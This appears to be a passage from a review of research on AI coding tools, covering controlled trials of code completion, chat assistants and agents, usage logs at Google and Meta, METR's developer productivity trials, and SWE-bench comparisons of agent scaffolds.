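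People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. Those using GPT-3.5, through either chat or code completion, took 78 seconds less (p = 0.04), equivalent to 24% more output per hour. But they didn't complete significantly more tasks, possibly because the session lasted only 35 minutes. Performance was similar with chat and completion, but people rated chat as much more helpful.

The control group couldn't search the web, which probably made AI look better than it would have in an office. But the models never saw the task description unless the participant typed it in, and participants complained that the AI lacked context. With AI, participants took 26% less time to rearrange data and 17% less to edit existing code, but 11% more to solve algorithm puzzles.

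Stronger models helped, up to a point. With chat, people using the larger of two open Code Llama models from Meta finished tasks 23% faster than those using the smaller one. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger Code Llama on a standard coding benchmark, but its users were only 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o brought no clear gain over GPT-3.5, although the researchers added that group later and didn't assign people to it at random. At least on short tasks, something other than the model had begun to limit speed. Most of the authors worked at universities or IBM, but Hussein Mozannar, one of the two lead authors, was also affiliated with Microsoft Research. Microsoft sells Copilot through GitHub, but the study didn't test Copilot.

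*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which 52 developers were given two tasks using Trio, a Python library new to them, and half could consult GPT-4o. The chat assistant could write a complete, correct answer on request, but using it did not save a significant amount of time. Some people spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions, while those who handed over all the coding did gain some speed, so conversation with the assistant took up part of the time it could have saved. The AI group later scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library. Tamkin worked at Anthropic and Shen did the research through its fellowship programme, but they tested a competitor's model and the result did not favour AI assistance.

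Classroom trials found larger benefits. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), two groups of beginners learning C took turns using ChatGPT, and whichever group had it finished the lab work faster and wrote better code. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared ChatGPT with Google searches. Students using ChatGPT performed better but retained less, and they regarded only 45% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81% in the search group. Beginners' exercises are more like the web server than a company's codebase, so these gains are poor evidence about professional work.

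### The range for tools without agency

Converting time savings into extra output per hour puts the main trials on one scale.

| Trial | Tool | Work | Gain in output | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaithilingam and colleagues | Completion | Short exercises | 12% | Could be zero |
| Peng and colleagues | Completion | Small new program | 126% | 27% to about 800% |
| Cui and colleagues | Completion | Ordinary company work | 26% | 6% to 46% |
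| Paradis and colleagues | Completion and editing features | Change to existing code | 27% | −3% to 67% |
| Mozannar and colleagues | GPT-3.5, completion or chat | Short exercises | 24% | No rise in tasks completed |
| Shen and Tamkin | Chat | Learning a new library | No clear gain | Could be zero |

Professionals who actually used the tools most likely produced around 25% more output, and the best-supported range is roughly 5% to 45%. This estimate comes mainly from trials of code completion, because none of the chat trials covered here measured ordinary work in a company. Gains can be much larger on small new programs, and there may be none on tasks that require learning something unfamiliar.

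Nearly all the models in these trials are now several generations old. The freelancers' version of Copilot ran on OpenAI's original Codex model, and the strongest model in the two chat trials with published timings was GPT-4o, from 2024. The trials therefore measure older models without autonomy, and a current model limited to the same completion or chat interface could do considerably better.

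## How much code completion and chat produced in everyday work

The companies that built completion tools for their own staff logged each suggestion and whether the programmer accepted it. These logs cover several years of ordinary work and several generations of models. They measure how much code the tools supplied, but it is harder to tell from them how much work the tools saved.

### How often programmers accepted suggestions

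The acceptance rate is the number of suggestions that programmers accept divided by the number they see. Google and Meta counted only suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, long enough for someone to notice them.

In July 2022, developers at Google accepted 25% of single-line suggestions and 34% of longer ones (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, 2022). Google's rate rose to 37% in June 2024 and 45% in March 2025. Meta introduced a similar tool, CodeCompose, in the spring of 2023, and its developers accepted 22% of 4.5 million suggestions (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale*, 2023). Copilot's rate was about 20–30%, according to research reviewed in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024).

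Better models were only one reason for such increases. In 2022 Google added a rule-based checker that discarded suggestions containing certain errors, such as references to things that didn't exist. In Go, about 8% of suggestions would not have compiled, and the checker removed 80% of those. Over the next six weeks, acceptance of single-line suggestions rose by a factor of 1.9 in languages with the checker and 1.3 in those without it. Tabachnyk and Nikolov presume this was because developers trusted the tool more. The languages may have differed in other ways, but the checker is a small example of a fixed pipeline making a model more useful.

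### The share of new code

Google and Meta also published the share of characters that came from accepted suggestions. The later Google figures come from *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) and *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Company | Acceptance rate | Share of characters | Does the total include pasted text? |
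|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Google | 25–34% | About 3% | Not stated |
| Spring 2023 | Meta | 22% | 8% | Not large pastes |
| June 2024 | Google | 37% | 50% | No |
| March 2025 | Google | 45% | 70.6% | No |
| March 2025 | Google | 45% | 28.7% | Yes, except very large pastes |

The last two rows cover the same four weeks. Together they imply that of every 100 characters added in Google's editor, completion supplied about 29, while engineers typed 12 and pasted 59. Completion had therefore taken over most of the typing, but pasting still added the most text. Code copied from a chat window would presumably count as pasted text, so these figures may leave out much of what chat assistants wrote.

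Even on the lower measure, completion's share rose about ninefold in under three years. During this period Google moved to larger models and improved the software around them, but neither change gave the model more autonomy. One software change let the tool reuse earlier predictions as an engineer kept typing, so suggestions appeared sooner and changed less from one keystroke to the next. This raised completion's share of characters by 41%. Google then gave the model more relevant code from the engineer's open files, and the share rose by 11% in a two-week randomised experiment with more than 2,500 people in each group. The larger input made the tool slower, but people accepted more of its suggestions.

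Google's public statements are harder to interpret. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of new code, and in April 2025 that it generated more than 30%, according to State of AI's *Google's Gemini Code Assist*. His first figure was half the share that Google's engineers had published four months earlier. He probably counted pasted text in the total, since the 28.7% measured in March 2025 falls between his two figures, but his statements did not define "generated".

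The series for tools without agency has to stop at about this point, because later figures may include code written by agents. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI wrote 20–30% of the code in some projects, but Copilot's agent mode had by then been in preview for two months. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* gives Google's figure for 2026, which includes large jobs such as migrating whole codebases and so no longer measures what completion can do.

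### Why a share of code is not a share of work

Suppose a completion tool shows a programmer 120 suggestions in a workday and the programmer accepts 30, an acceptance rate of 25%. If each accepted suggestion contains 40 characters, the tool has supplied 1,200 characters. If the programmer types another 1,200, the tool's share of characters is 50%. Adding 1,600 pasted characters to the total would reduce that share to 30%.

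Suppose each accepted suggestion saves 40 seconds of typing and remembering names, and reading each suggestion, accepted or not, takes 5 seconds. The 30 accepted suggestions then save 20 minutes, and reading all 120 takes 10 minutes. The net saving is 10 minutes, about 2% of the workday.

Now suppose the company adjusts the tool to show only the 40 suggestions it rates most likely to be right, and the programmer accepts 24 of them.

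| | Shows 120 suggestions | Shows 40 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | 30 | 24 |
| Acceptance rate | 25% | 60% |
| Characters from the tool | 1,200 | 960 |
| Characters typed | 1,200 | 1,440 |
| Share of characters, without pasting | 50% | 40% |
| Time saved by accepted suggestions | 20 min | 16 min |
| Time spent reading suggestions | 10 min | 3 min 20 s |
| Net saving | 10 min | 12 min 40 s |
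| Share of the working day saved | 2.1% | 2.6% |

In this invented example, the adjusted tool writes less of the code but saves more time. Acceptance rate and share of code written can also diverge in real use. At Meta, programmers accepted more of CodeCompose's suggestions in Python (22%) than in Rust (17%), yet the tool wrote a slightly smaller share of the Python code (8%) than of the Rust code (9%).

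The share of characters a tool writes can also understate its value. In 2022, when completion supplied only about 3% of Google's new code, it shortened the time between builds and tests by 6% compared with a control group. A short suggestion can spare someone a search for the right function. One Meta engineer reported that a single operation could have hundreds of possible arguments, and that looking up each one used to take several minutes.

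Programmers don't keep all the suggested code they accept. *Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022) describes a programmer who accepted a 15-line suggestion and immediately deleted most of its contents, keeping only the outline. A count of accepted characters would include all 15 lines. According to Michels and colleagues, studies of AI coding appear to disagree partly because output volume is confused with productivity.

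### Estimates from public code

Another way to measure AI's contribution is to look for signs of it in finished code, which can catch code from chat assistants as well as from completion. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) did this for Python functions, which are self-contained blocks of code. The study started mainly with functions people wrote in 2018, before capable models existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from that description. The study then trained a classifier on both the human and AI versions. Given one new function of each kind, the classifier rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 96% of the time.

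Researchers used a classifier to detect AI-written code in 31 million functions from public GitHub projects. AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions from US developers in the last quarter of 2024, up from about 5% in 2022, according to the final results summarised in Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. The share was 23–24% in Germany and France, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. AI's share jumped after the releases of Copilot's preview, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of those releases introduced both a new model and a new way of working, so the jumps don't show which mattered more.

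The researchers estimate that this use of AI raised developers' output, measured in commits, by 3.6% (2.4% in their first draft). If the AI-written 29% of functions had been added to what developers would have written anyway, output would have risen by 29/71, or 41%. Functions and commits are different units, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most AI-written functions replaced code that developers would have written themselves. Those developers may have finished sooner and spent the time on something else, which a count of public commits would not show.

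The 3.6% is less certain than the 29% because it comes from comparing the same developers in periods when they used more or less AI, and people may use AI more when they are busy for other reasons. The classifier's mistakes probably bias the estimate downwards. The results also differ from those of several trials on who benefits. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced ones showed a measurable gain. The data cover only open-source Python, so they may not represent private company code.

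### How programmers spent their time with completion

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied what programmers do between one Copilot suggestion and the next. They recorded the screens of 21 people using Copilot on a programming task that took about 12 minutes on average. Each person then watched their own recording and labelled every short segment with what they had been doing, such as "writing new code" or "waiting for a suggestion".

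In a study of 21 people using Copilot, checking suggestions took more time than any other activity, averaging 22.4% of the session. Writing new code took 14%. All the activities that existed only because of Copilot, including waiting for suggestions and writing prompts, took 51.5%. Some of that time may have replaced time spent searching the web or working out the code, but we don't know how much because no group worked without Copilot. The tasks were also short, 11 of the participants had never used Copilot, and the time spent checking varied a lot from person to person.

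Participants in a study by Mozannar and colleagues often accepted a Copilot suggestion before checking it properly, either to read it with syntax highlighting or to see what Copilot would suggest next. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of the ones they had checked first. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that this habit inflates acceptance rates, and they recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions are still in the code after, for example, ten minutes.

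The usefulness of code completion depends largely on whether the programmer already knows what to write. Barke and colleagues watched 20 people, mostly from universities, use Copilot on tasks in four programming languages, and found two ways of working. In one, "acceleration", the programmer knows the next step and uses Copilot to get there faster. One participant typed the start of a command to send a message and accepted the rest at once. People in this mode judged suggestions quickly by looking for function names or a structure they expected. Long suggestions interrupted them, and three participants had turned Copilot off before the study partly because of these distractions.

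In "exploration", the programmer isn't sure how to proceed. Participants wrote a request as a comment in the code, compared several suggestions, then read the code closely or looked up the documentation. Several used Copilot in place of Stack Overflow. Participants spent a total of 249 minutes in exploration and 105 in acceleration, though this ratio reflects tasks that deliberately included unfamiliar libraries.

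Autonomy might matter more when a programmer is exploring than when they are accelerating. A programmer who is accelerating has already chosen the next step, so a tool that chooses it again adds little. Exploring often involves trying something, looking at the result and changing the request, and an agent can take over that loop.

### What people asked for in words

Chat assistants do many things that produce no code. In real conversations with AI, developers ask it to explain existing code, suggest ideas for new features, and find and fix bugs, according to Chen and colleagues' summary of the research. If an assistant explains an error message and the programmer then changes one character, a measure of AI-written code will record almost nothing. Chat also requires people to compose requests, which completion mostly avoids, and earlier studies found that they spent a lot of their time doing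 this.

Google's Transform Code feature sits between chat and completion. An engineer selects some code and types an instruction such as "add tests" or simply "fix", and the model proposes an edit. It is meant for small changes, and the average instruction is 37 characters long. Tabachnyk and colleagues reported in 2026 that users sent about 11 instructions a week and accepted 68% of the resulting edits. Convenience affected use here too. In a month-long randomised experiment, adding a button next to selected code increased the number of people using the feature by 64%, although the model was no more capable than before.

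The same researchers tried to measure whether Transform Code made engineers more productive. They compared 36,000 engineers who started using it during 2024 with 18,000 who didn't, adjusting for differences such as seniority and programming language. Adopters submitted 17.5% more finished changes a month than expected (95% confidence interval 15.9% to 19.0%). The effect was largest in the first two months.

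The narrow interval makes this result look more certain than it is. Engineers chose when to start using the feature, and active coding time per change, adjusted for the size of the change, did not clearly fall. If adopters submitted 17.5% more changes of similar size and spent about as long coding each one, they must have spent about 17.5% more time coding. The feature may have freed that time from other work, such as searching for information outside the editor, where searches became 3.6% shorter. But engineers may also have tried the feature just as they began a period of heavy coding. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes a long-standing difference between them less likely but doesn't rule out that coincidence. All the researchers worked at Google.

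### What the tools left to the programmer

Programmers who used code completion and chat still did most of the work surrounding the code, including setup and running the program. Chen and colleagues list Continue and Amazon CodeWhisperer among the tools that offered both features in spring 2025 but could not run terminal commands, create files or edit several files at once.

In a study by Barke and colleagues, Copilot wrote code for one participant that opened a file for reading only, and the program failed when it later tried to write to that file. The participant didn't recognise the cause, spent a long time adding code to fix an unrelated problem, and never finished the task. A simple script could have passed the error message to the model, but the mistake was in the line that opened the file, not the line that failed.

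Most of these tools also could not make changes across many files. Google's completion model could read at most 8,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), a tiny part of a large codebase, and write at most 128 at a time, or about a dozen lines. If renaming something in one file broke code in 20 others, the programmer had to find and visit each broken place.

Finally, someone had to decide whether the code was good enough. Google told investors in 2024 that engineers reviewed and accepted the AI-generated code, a condition that The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* considered more interesting than the percentage. AI had begun to help with review, and by June 2024 it helped engineers resolve more than 8% of their reviewers' comments. But Chandra and Tabachnyk observed that completion was also turning programmers into reviewers of suggestions, so each change now needed checking by its author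 during writing and again by a colleague.

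## Controlled trials once agents were available

Coding agents can take over jobs that completion and chat left to the programmer, such as setting up a project, running it and editing many files. To measure how much this helps, a trial needs to compare an agent with a chat assistant, not with no AI. Few researchers have made this comparison. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that the randomised field experiments it reviews all compare having AI with not having it. Two small trials with students compare an agent with a less autonomous tool. Two others, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, tested AI tools with experienced developers working on their own projects.

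### Copilot against OpenHands

In April and May 2025, Chen and colleagues had 20 students each work for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent that can edit files, run commands and browse the web. The order was random, and each student did the same type of task with both tools. Some students fixed bugs in well-known Python projects, and some added features such as a dark mode to the plotting library Matplotlib. The rest collected and analysed data from the web, such as home sales in Pearl City, Hawaii. All the students used Copilot at least once a week, and none had used an agent before.

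| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| Student's own time on solved tasks | 25.1 min | 12.5 min |
| Total time on solved tasks, including the agent's | 25.1 min | 27.9 min |

The success rates correspond to 5 and 12 of the 20 students, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). No student completed either data task with Copilot. The students' own time fell by half (p = 0.01), but the agent worked for about 15 minutes per solved task, so the total time was slightly longer.

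The 12.5 minutes cover reading what the agent had done and writing the next message. They exclude the time the agent spent working, even if the student just watched, and one student complained of "just kind of sitting there". The average for Copilot comes from only about five solutions. However, the tasks solved with OpenHands include some that nobody solved with Copilot, so the comparison may understate the time saved on tasks of equal difficulty.

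The models were similar but not identical. OpenHands always ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Copilot users could choose among several models, including that one and GPT-4o. Copilot's chat panel also had an agent mode, so the comparison was not strictly between an agent and a non-agentic tool. But the students using Copilot always ran the code themselves, which suggests they made little use of agent mode.

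Three of the four authors, Valerie Chen, Robert Brennan and Graham Neubig, were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, and the researchers judged the correctness of the code themselves. But other features of the design worked against the agent, because the students already knew Copilot and the researchers chose bug fixes and data problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone. OpenHands's successes on those tasks therefore came from a person and an agent together, and are evidence for supervised agents more than for unattended ones.

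### Where the students saved time

AI wrote most of the first version of the code with either tool, so OpenHands did not save time by writing it. Students generally pasted the task description into the chat and let the model answer. With Copilot, some had to add details that OpenHands could find by reading the project's files, and sometimes had to create new files themselves.

Larger differences came from setting up the software environment, running the code and debugging. OpenHands could do all three itself, and students asked it to run the code, explain its changes or fix whatever looked wrong. One student told the agent that dark mode couldn't be switched off and left it to find out why.

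Part of the saving on setup may have come from students using OpenHands through a web application that the researchers had prepared, but Copilot on their own computers. That would not explain the saving on debugging.

Time savings were smallest on bug fixes, which also seemed to be the hardest tasks. This is some evidence against the argument that agents help most when the crucial fact can be found only by running the code, although there were too few students to compare task types reliably. The agent also did unwanted work. It surprised one student by creating ten files of more than 1,000 lines each.

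Students strongly agreed that OpenHands let them do new tasks, and they reported less mental effort. Their answers on speed and satisfaction were inconclusive, and 55% said they understood Copilot's output better. They tended to prefer Copilot for future work, even though they succeeded more often with OpenHands.

### Finishing the code without understanding it

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand code that an agent writes for them. 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a browser version of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols placed per turn. Each student was randomly assigned one of two assistants, both running on GPT-4.1.

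One group had an agent that edited the project's files, and students could accept or reject its changes. The other had a chatbot that had no access to the code and only helped with syntax, using snippets a few lines long. The researchers restricted the chatbot so that students would have to write the program themselves. An ordinary chat assistant would have written most of the game on request. The agent proposed edits but apparently didn't run the game and react to what happened, so by the definition used here, it was closer to Copilot's edit mode than to a full coding agent.

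Students with the agent finished faster and met more requirements. They then answered 12 questions about their own code without access to the whole program.

| What the question tested | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the names of functions and page elements | 70% | 79% |
| Picking their own code from two equivalent versions | 59% | 96% |
| Explaining the purpose of a piece of code | 63% | 86% |
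| Predicting what a change would do | 74% | 75% |

Students with the agent could barely recognise the code they had submitted, as their score in the second row is close to the 50% expected from guessing. But they could predict the effect of a change about as well as the chatbot group. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people how a program behaves.

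Next, everyone had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, using only the restricted chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. A statistical model suggests that two effects cancelled out. Starting from better code raised the agent group's score by about 18 percentage points, and weaker understanding lowered it by about 20. Overall, having used the agent raised scores by an estimated 4 points, with a confidence interval from −16 to +24.

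Careful review seemed to reduce the loss of understanding but not remove it. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next request. But there were only seven careful reviewers, and they knew somewhat more about web programming beforehand. In 79% of requests, students just copied a requirement from the instructions.

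Students recognised that the agent weakened their understanding, but they still preferred it to the chatbot. On a five-point scale, even the chatbot group rated the agent 3.9 for future tasks and the chatbot 2.7. The option to switch between them scored 4.1. All the authors worked at universities.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. The developers already knew this code, unlike a student new to a codebase, who has much to gain from a tool that can explore it. METR paid them $150 an hour to do tasks they already wanted to do.

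Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as they could in a study that counts pull requests.

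METR estimated the effect with the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F

where T is the time the task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The other symbols are numbers that the analysis fits to the data. The proportional change in time due to AI is

S = e^β − 1

By chance, the tasks done with AI looked slightly harder beforehand, and including the forecast in the equation corrects for this. Average times were 34% longer with AI, but the estimated increase after this correction is 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Taking 19% longer means producing 16% less per hour. The developers timed themselves, but METR found almost the same slowdown when it used the length of their screen recordings.

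In the tasks where this trial allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. They used Cursor's agent and composer features in 55% of these tasks and its chat in 48%, so they used both in some. They also had code completion in the vast majority. In 16% of the recorded sessions that METR examined, they prompted no model. The 19% is therefore the effect of access to this mixture of tools, and METR did not estimate a separate effect for the agent.

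With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the solution himself.

Familiarity with the work also seemed to matter, as the slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well. One specialist thought "there is no way agent mode can do better than me" on his part of the codebase. Another developer, who was new to a feature of Git, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. METR also had early evidence that agents working alone with Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for these projects, but they typically left out tests or documentation,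 or broke the project's style rules, so someone still had to finish the work.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced the time by 20%, but their tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI. Outside economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

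A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without AI, and may mistake lower effort for higher speed. Some developers in METR's trial said working with AI felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor afterward. They may have willingly traded some speed for ease, but that wouldn't explain why they thought they had been faster.

People don't always overestimate the benefit. The freelancers in the web server experiment underestimated it, and in the OpenHands trial, the students' mixed ratings of speed matched the similar total times. Balepur and colleagues found that students' ratings of their own understanding also matched their test scores reasonably well. People may judge their understanding of code better than the time it saved them, because they can notice a line they can't explain.

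Later reports of larger gains need the same caution. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. March 2025 falls within the period when METR measured a slowdown, although value isn't the same as speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed.

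### Why the follow-up failed

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR trial, which started in August 2025. It used the same method as the first, with newer tools and 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

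| Developers | Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | −16% |
| 10 returning | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | +22% |
| 47 new | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | +4% |

Taken at face value, the results show the same kind of developer going from a slowdown to a possible speedup in less than a year. But both later intervals include zero, and METR (2026) considered the results an unreliable measure of what AI tools could do by then.

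One problem was that more developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

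Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 5 minutes on seven of them and 60 minutes on the other three. In total, it saves 215 of 1,000 minutes, or 21.5%. If the developer withholds the three tasks with the large savings, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. But developers withheld tasks based on how much time they expected AI to save, and the first trial gives reason to doubt those expectations. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data to check whether the expectations were informative. It estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those where developers had expected AI to help substantially. That supports METR's view of the direction of the bias, but it doesn't confirm savings as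 large as some developers described.

Running agents in parallel also made task time harder to measure. Developers often did unrelated work while an agent was busy, and some found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. For example, if a task takes 50 minutes by hand, an agent might take 60 minutes to finish it, with the developer spending 15 of those minutes on the task and the other 45 on something else. Recorded as 60 minutes, the task took 20% longer with the agent, but recorded as 15, it took 70% less time. Either number could be correct, depending on whether the question is about the wait for a finished result or the developer's attention.

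Controlled trials worked best when AI was optional and developers did one thing at a time. Agents made both less common. Developers' refusal to work without AI is evidence that they value it, but it can't show whether they value speed, lower effort or the ability to do several things at once.

### METR's later results

By November 2026, METR had begun testing one AI model against another rather than against no AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

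Everyone was given the same task, so participants couldn't withhold the tasks where AI helps most. Both groups had AI throughout, so nobody had to work without it. The result is direct evidence that a better model can greatly increase what a person achieves, even when they already have a capable one. But this was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured goal, so the gain on ordinary software work could be quite different.

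METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers real work inside a leading AI company, but it wasn't a controlled trial, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Depending on the analysis, the pace could have been 1.1 to 2.9 times what it was before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The assessment measures the combined effect of the company's AI, so we can't tell from it how much agents contributed.

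### New tasks, attention and elapsed time

Trials of AI coding tools can disagree partly because they measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research, while a typical study used five. Results in the trials here differ depending on whether researchers measured the number of completed tasks, the person's own time or the time until the work was finished.

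The evidence for agents is strongest for tasks that people would otherwise leave unfinished. Chen and colleagues found a large effect in the OpenHands trial, and the developers in METR's study also described AI as more useful on unfamiliar work. But the OpenHands trial had a 40-minute limit, so slower work could count as failure. A patient student with Copilot might have solved some of the same tasks in two hours. The trial shows that an agent made more tasks feasible in one sitting, but it doesn't show that those tasks couldn't be done with chat.

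The saving in attention is also promising, but its value depends on what the person does while waiting. In the OpenHands trial, suppose a student can put a fraction u of the agent's working time to good use elsewhere. The effective cost of a solved task in minutes is then

12.5 + 15.4 × (1 − u)

If u is zero, the agent takes 27.9 minutes of the person's time, more than the 25.1 minutes with Copilot. The two are equal when u is about 0.18, which means the person uses nearly three of the 15 minutes productively. If u is one half, the agent takes about 20 minutes. These figures leave out the effort of switching between tasks and any time spent later relearning code that the person didn't read carefully. The students who built the game with an agent had the second problem within the hour.

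The evidence that agents save elapsed time is weaker. The agent took slightly longer than Copilot in the student trial, and METR's experienced developers were slower with AI in early 2025. They were probably faster with it by the end of that year, but the later trial can't reliably measure the gain. Between METR's two trials, models improved and developers moved towards agents such as Claude Code and Codex, so the trials can't separate the effects of these two changes.

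The two student trials came closest to separating the effect of autonomy from that of the model. Balepur and colleagues used the same model for both groups but prevented the chatbot from writing substantial code. Chen and colleagues let the chat assistant write as much as it could but did not hold the model fixed. An unrestricted chat assistant running on the agent's model might have completed more tasks than either comparison suggests.

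## The same model with and without an agent loop

Researchers can use benchmarks to separate the agent's effect from the model's, which the student trials couldn't fully do. They can run one model on the same tasks with and without a loop and mark the answers automatically. They vary the scaffold, the software that supplies the model's context and tools and controls when the model runs. Most of these comparisons use SWE-bench or a variant of it, with models released in 2024 and 2025.

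### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench contains 2,294 real issues from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Developers fixed each issue in a pull request that also changed the project's tests. The AI system receives the issue and the codebase from before the fix, and returns a patch, which is a set of edits.

The benchmark's software applies the patch and runs tests that the system wasn't given. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others passed before and must still pass, which catches patches that break something else. A patch gets credit only if it passes every test.

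Two subsets are cheaper to run. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 that human reviewers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. A model can still fail after restructuring code sensibly, for instance by renaming a method that the tests call, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

The tasks are mostly small. The average correct patch in Verified changes about 14 lines in 1.25 files, according to *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (Xiang, He and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that scores rose quickly, from 1.2% in October 2023 to 80.2% for an agent running on Claude 4 Opus.

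### One bug, with and without a loop

The Astropy bug described earlier, in which nesting a model makes each output appear to depend on both inputs, is one of the SWE-bench tasks. When the function combines two models, it fills part of a table with ones instead of copying in the results already computed for the inner model. Correcting this takes a one-line change.

SWE-agent and OpenHands are agents that let the model explore freely. SWE-agent gives the model commands for searching, viewing and editing files and running tests, while OpenHands lets it act by writing and running code. After each action, the scaffold adds the output to a record that the model reads before choosing its next action. This continues until the model submits a patch or reaches a limit, often 50 or 60 rounds.

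On the Astropy bug, the language model might search for the function's name, open the file and write a short script that builds the nested model and prints the table. The table would have ones where there should be zeros, and the language model could then follow the calls to the faulty line, edit it and run the script again. If the script crashed because a package was missing, the language model could install the package before continuing.

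Agentless is a fixed pipeline with three stages:

1. Locate. The model sees the issue and a list of the project's files and names the suspicious ones. It then narrows the search to functions and lines.
2. Repair. The model sees the code around those lines and writes a replacement. The pipeline asks many times to collect different candidate patches.
3. Test. The model writes tests that should reproduce the bug. The pipeline runs these and the project's existing tests on every candidate, then uses the results and a majority vote to choose one.

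In the Astropy example, some candidate fixes might copy in the inner model's results, while others might add a special case for nested models that breaks something else. Those that copy in the results should do better on the tests. But if the model picked the wrong file in the first step, no later step would send it back to look elsewhere.

In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) simplified the search further by putting as much of the codebase as would fit, up to 2 million tokens, into one prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. To save space, they removed comments, test files and the files that looked least relevant. The model had to restate the relevant code, reason about the bug and write a patch in one reply. They collected eight patches per issue and chose among them with tests and voting, as Agentless does.

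### Scores with the model held fixed

Zan, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison in *Multi-SWE-bench*, running nine models with Agentless, SWE-agent and OpenHands. There is also a more recent pair of scores for Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives the score with an agent, and AnotherWrapper's *Swe Bench Verified Agentless* (2026) lists the score with the Agentless pipeline.

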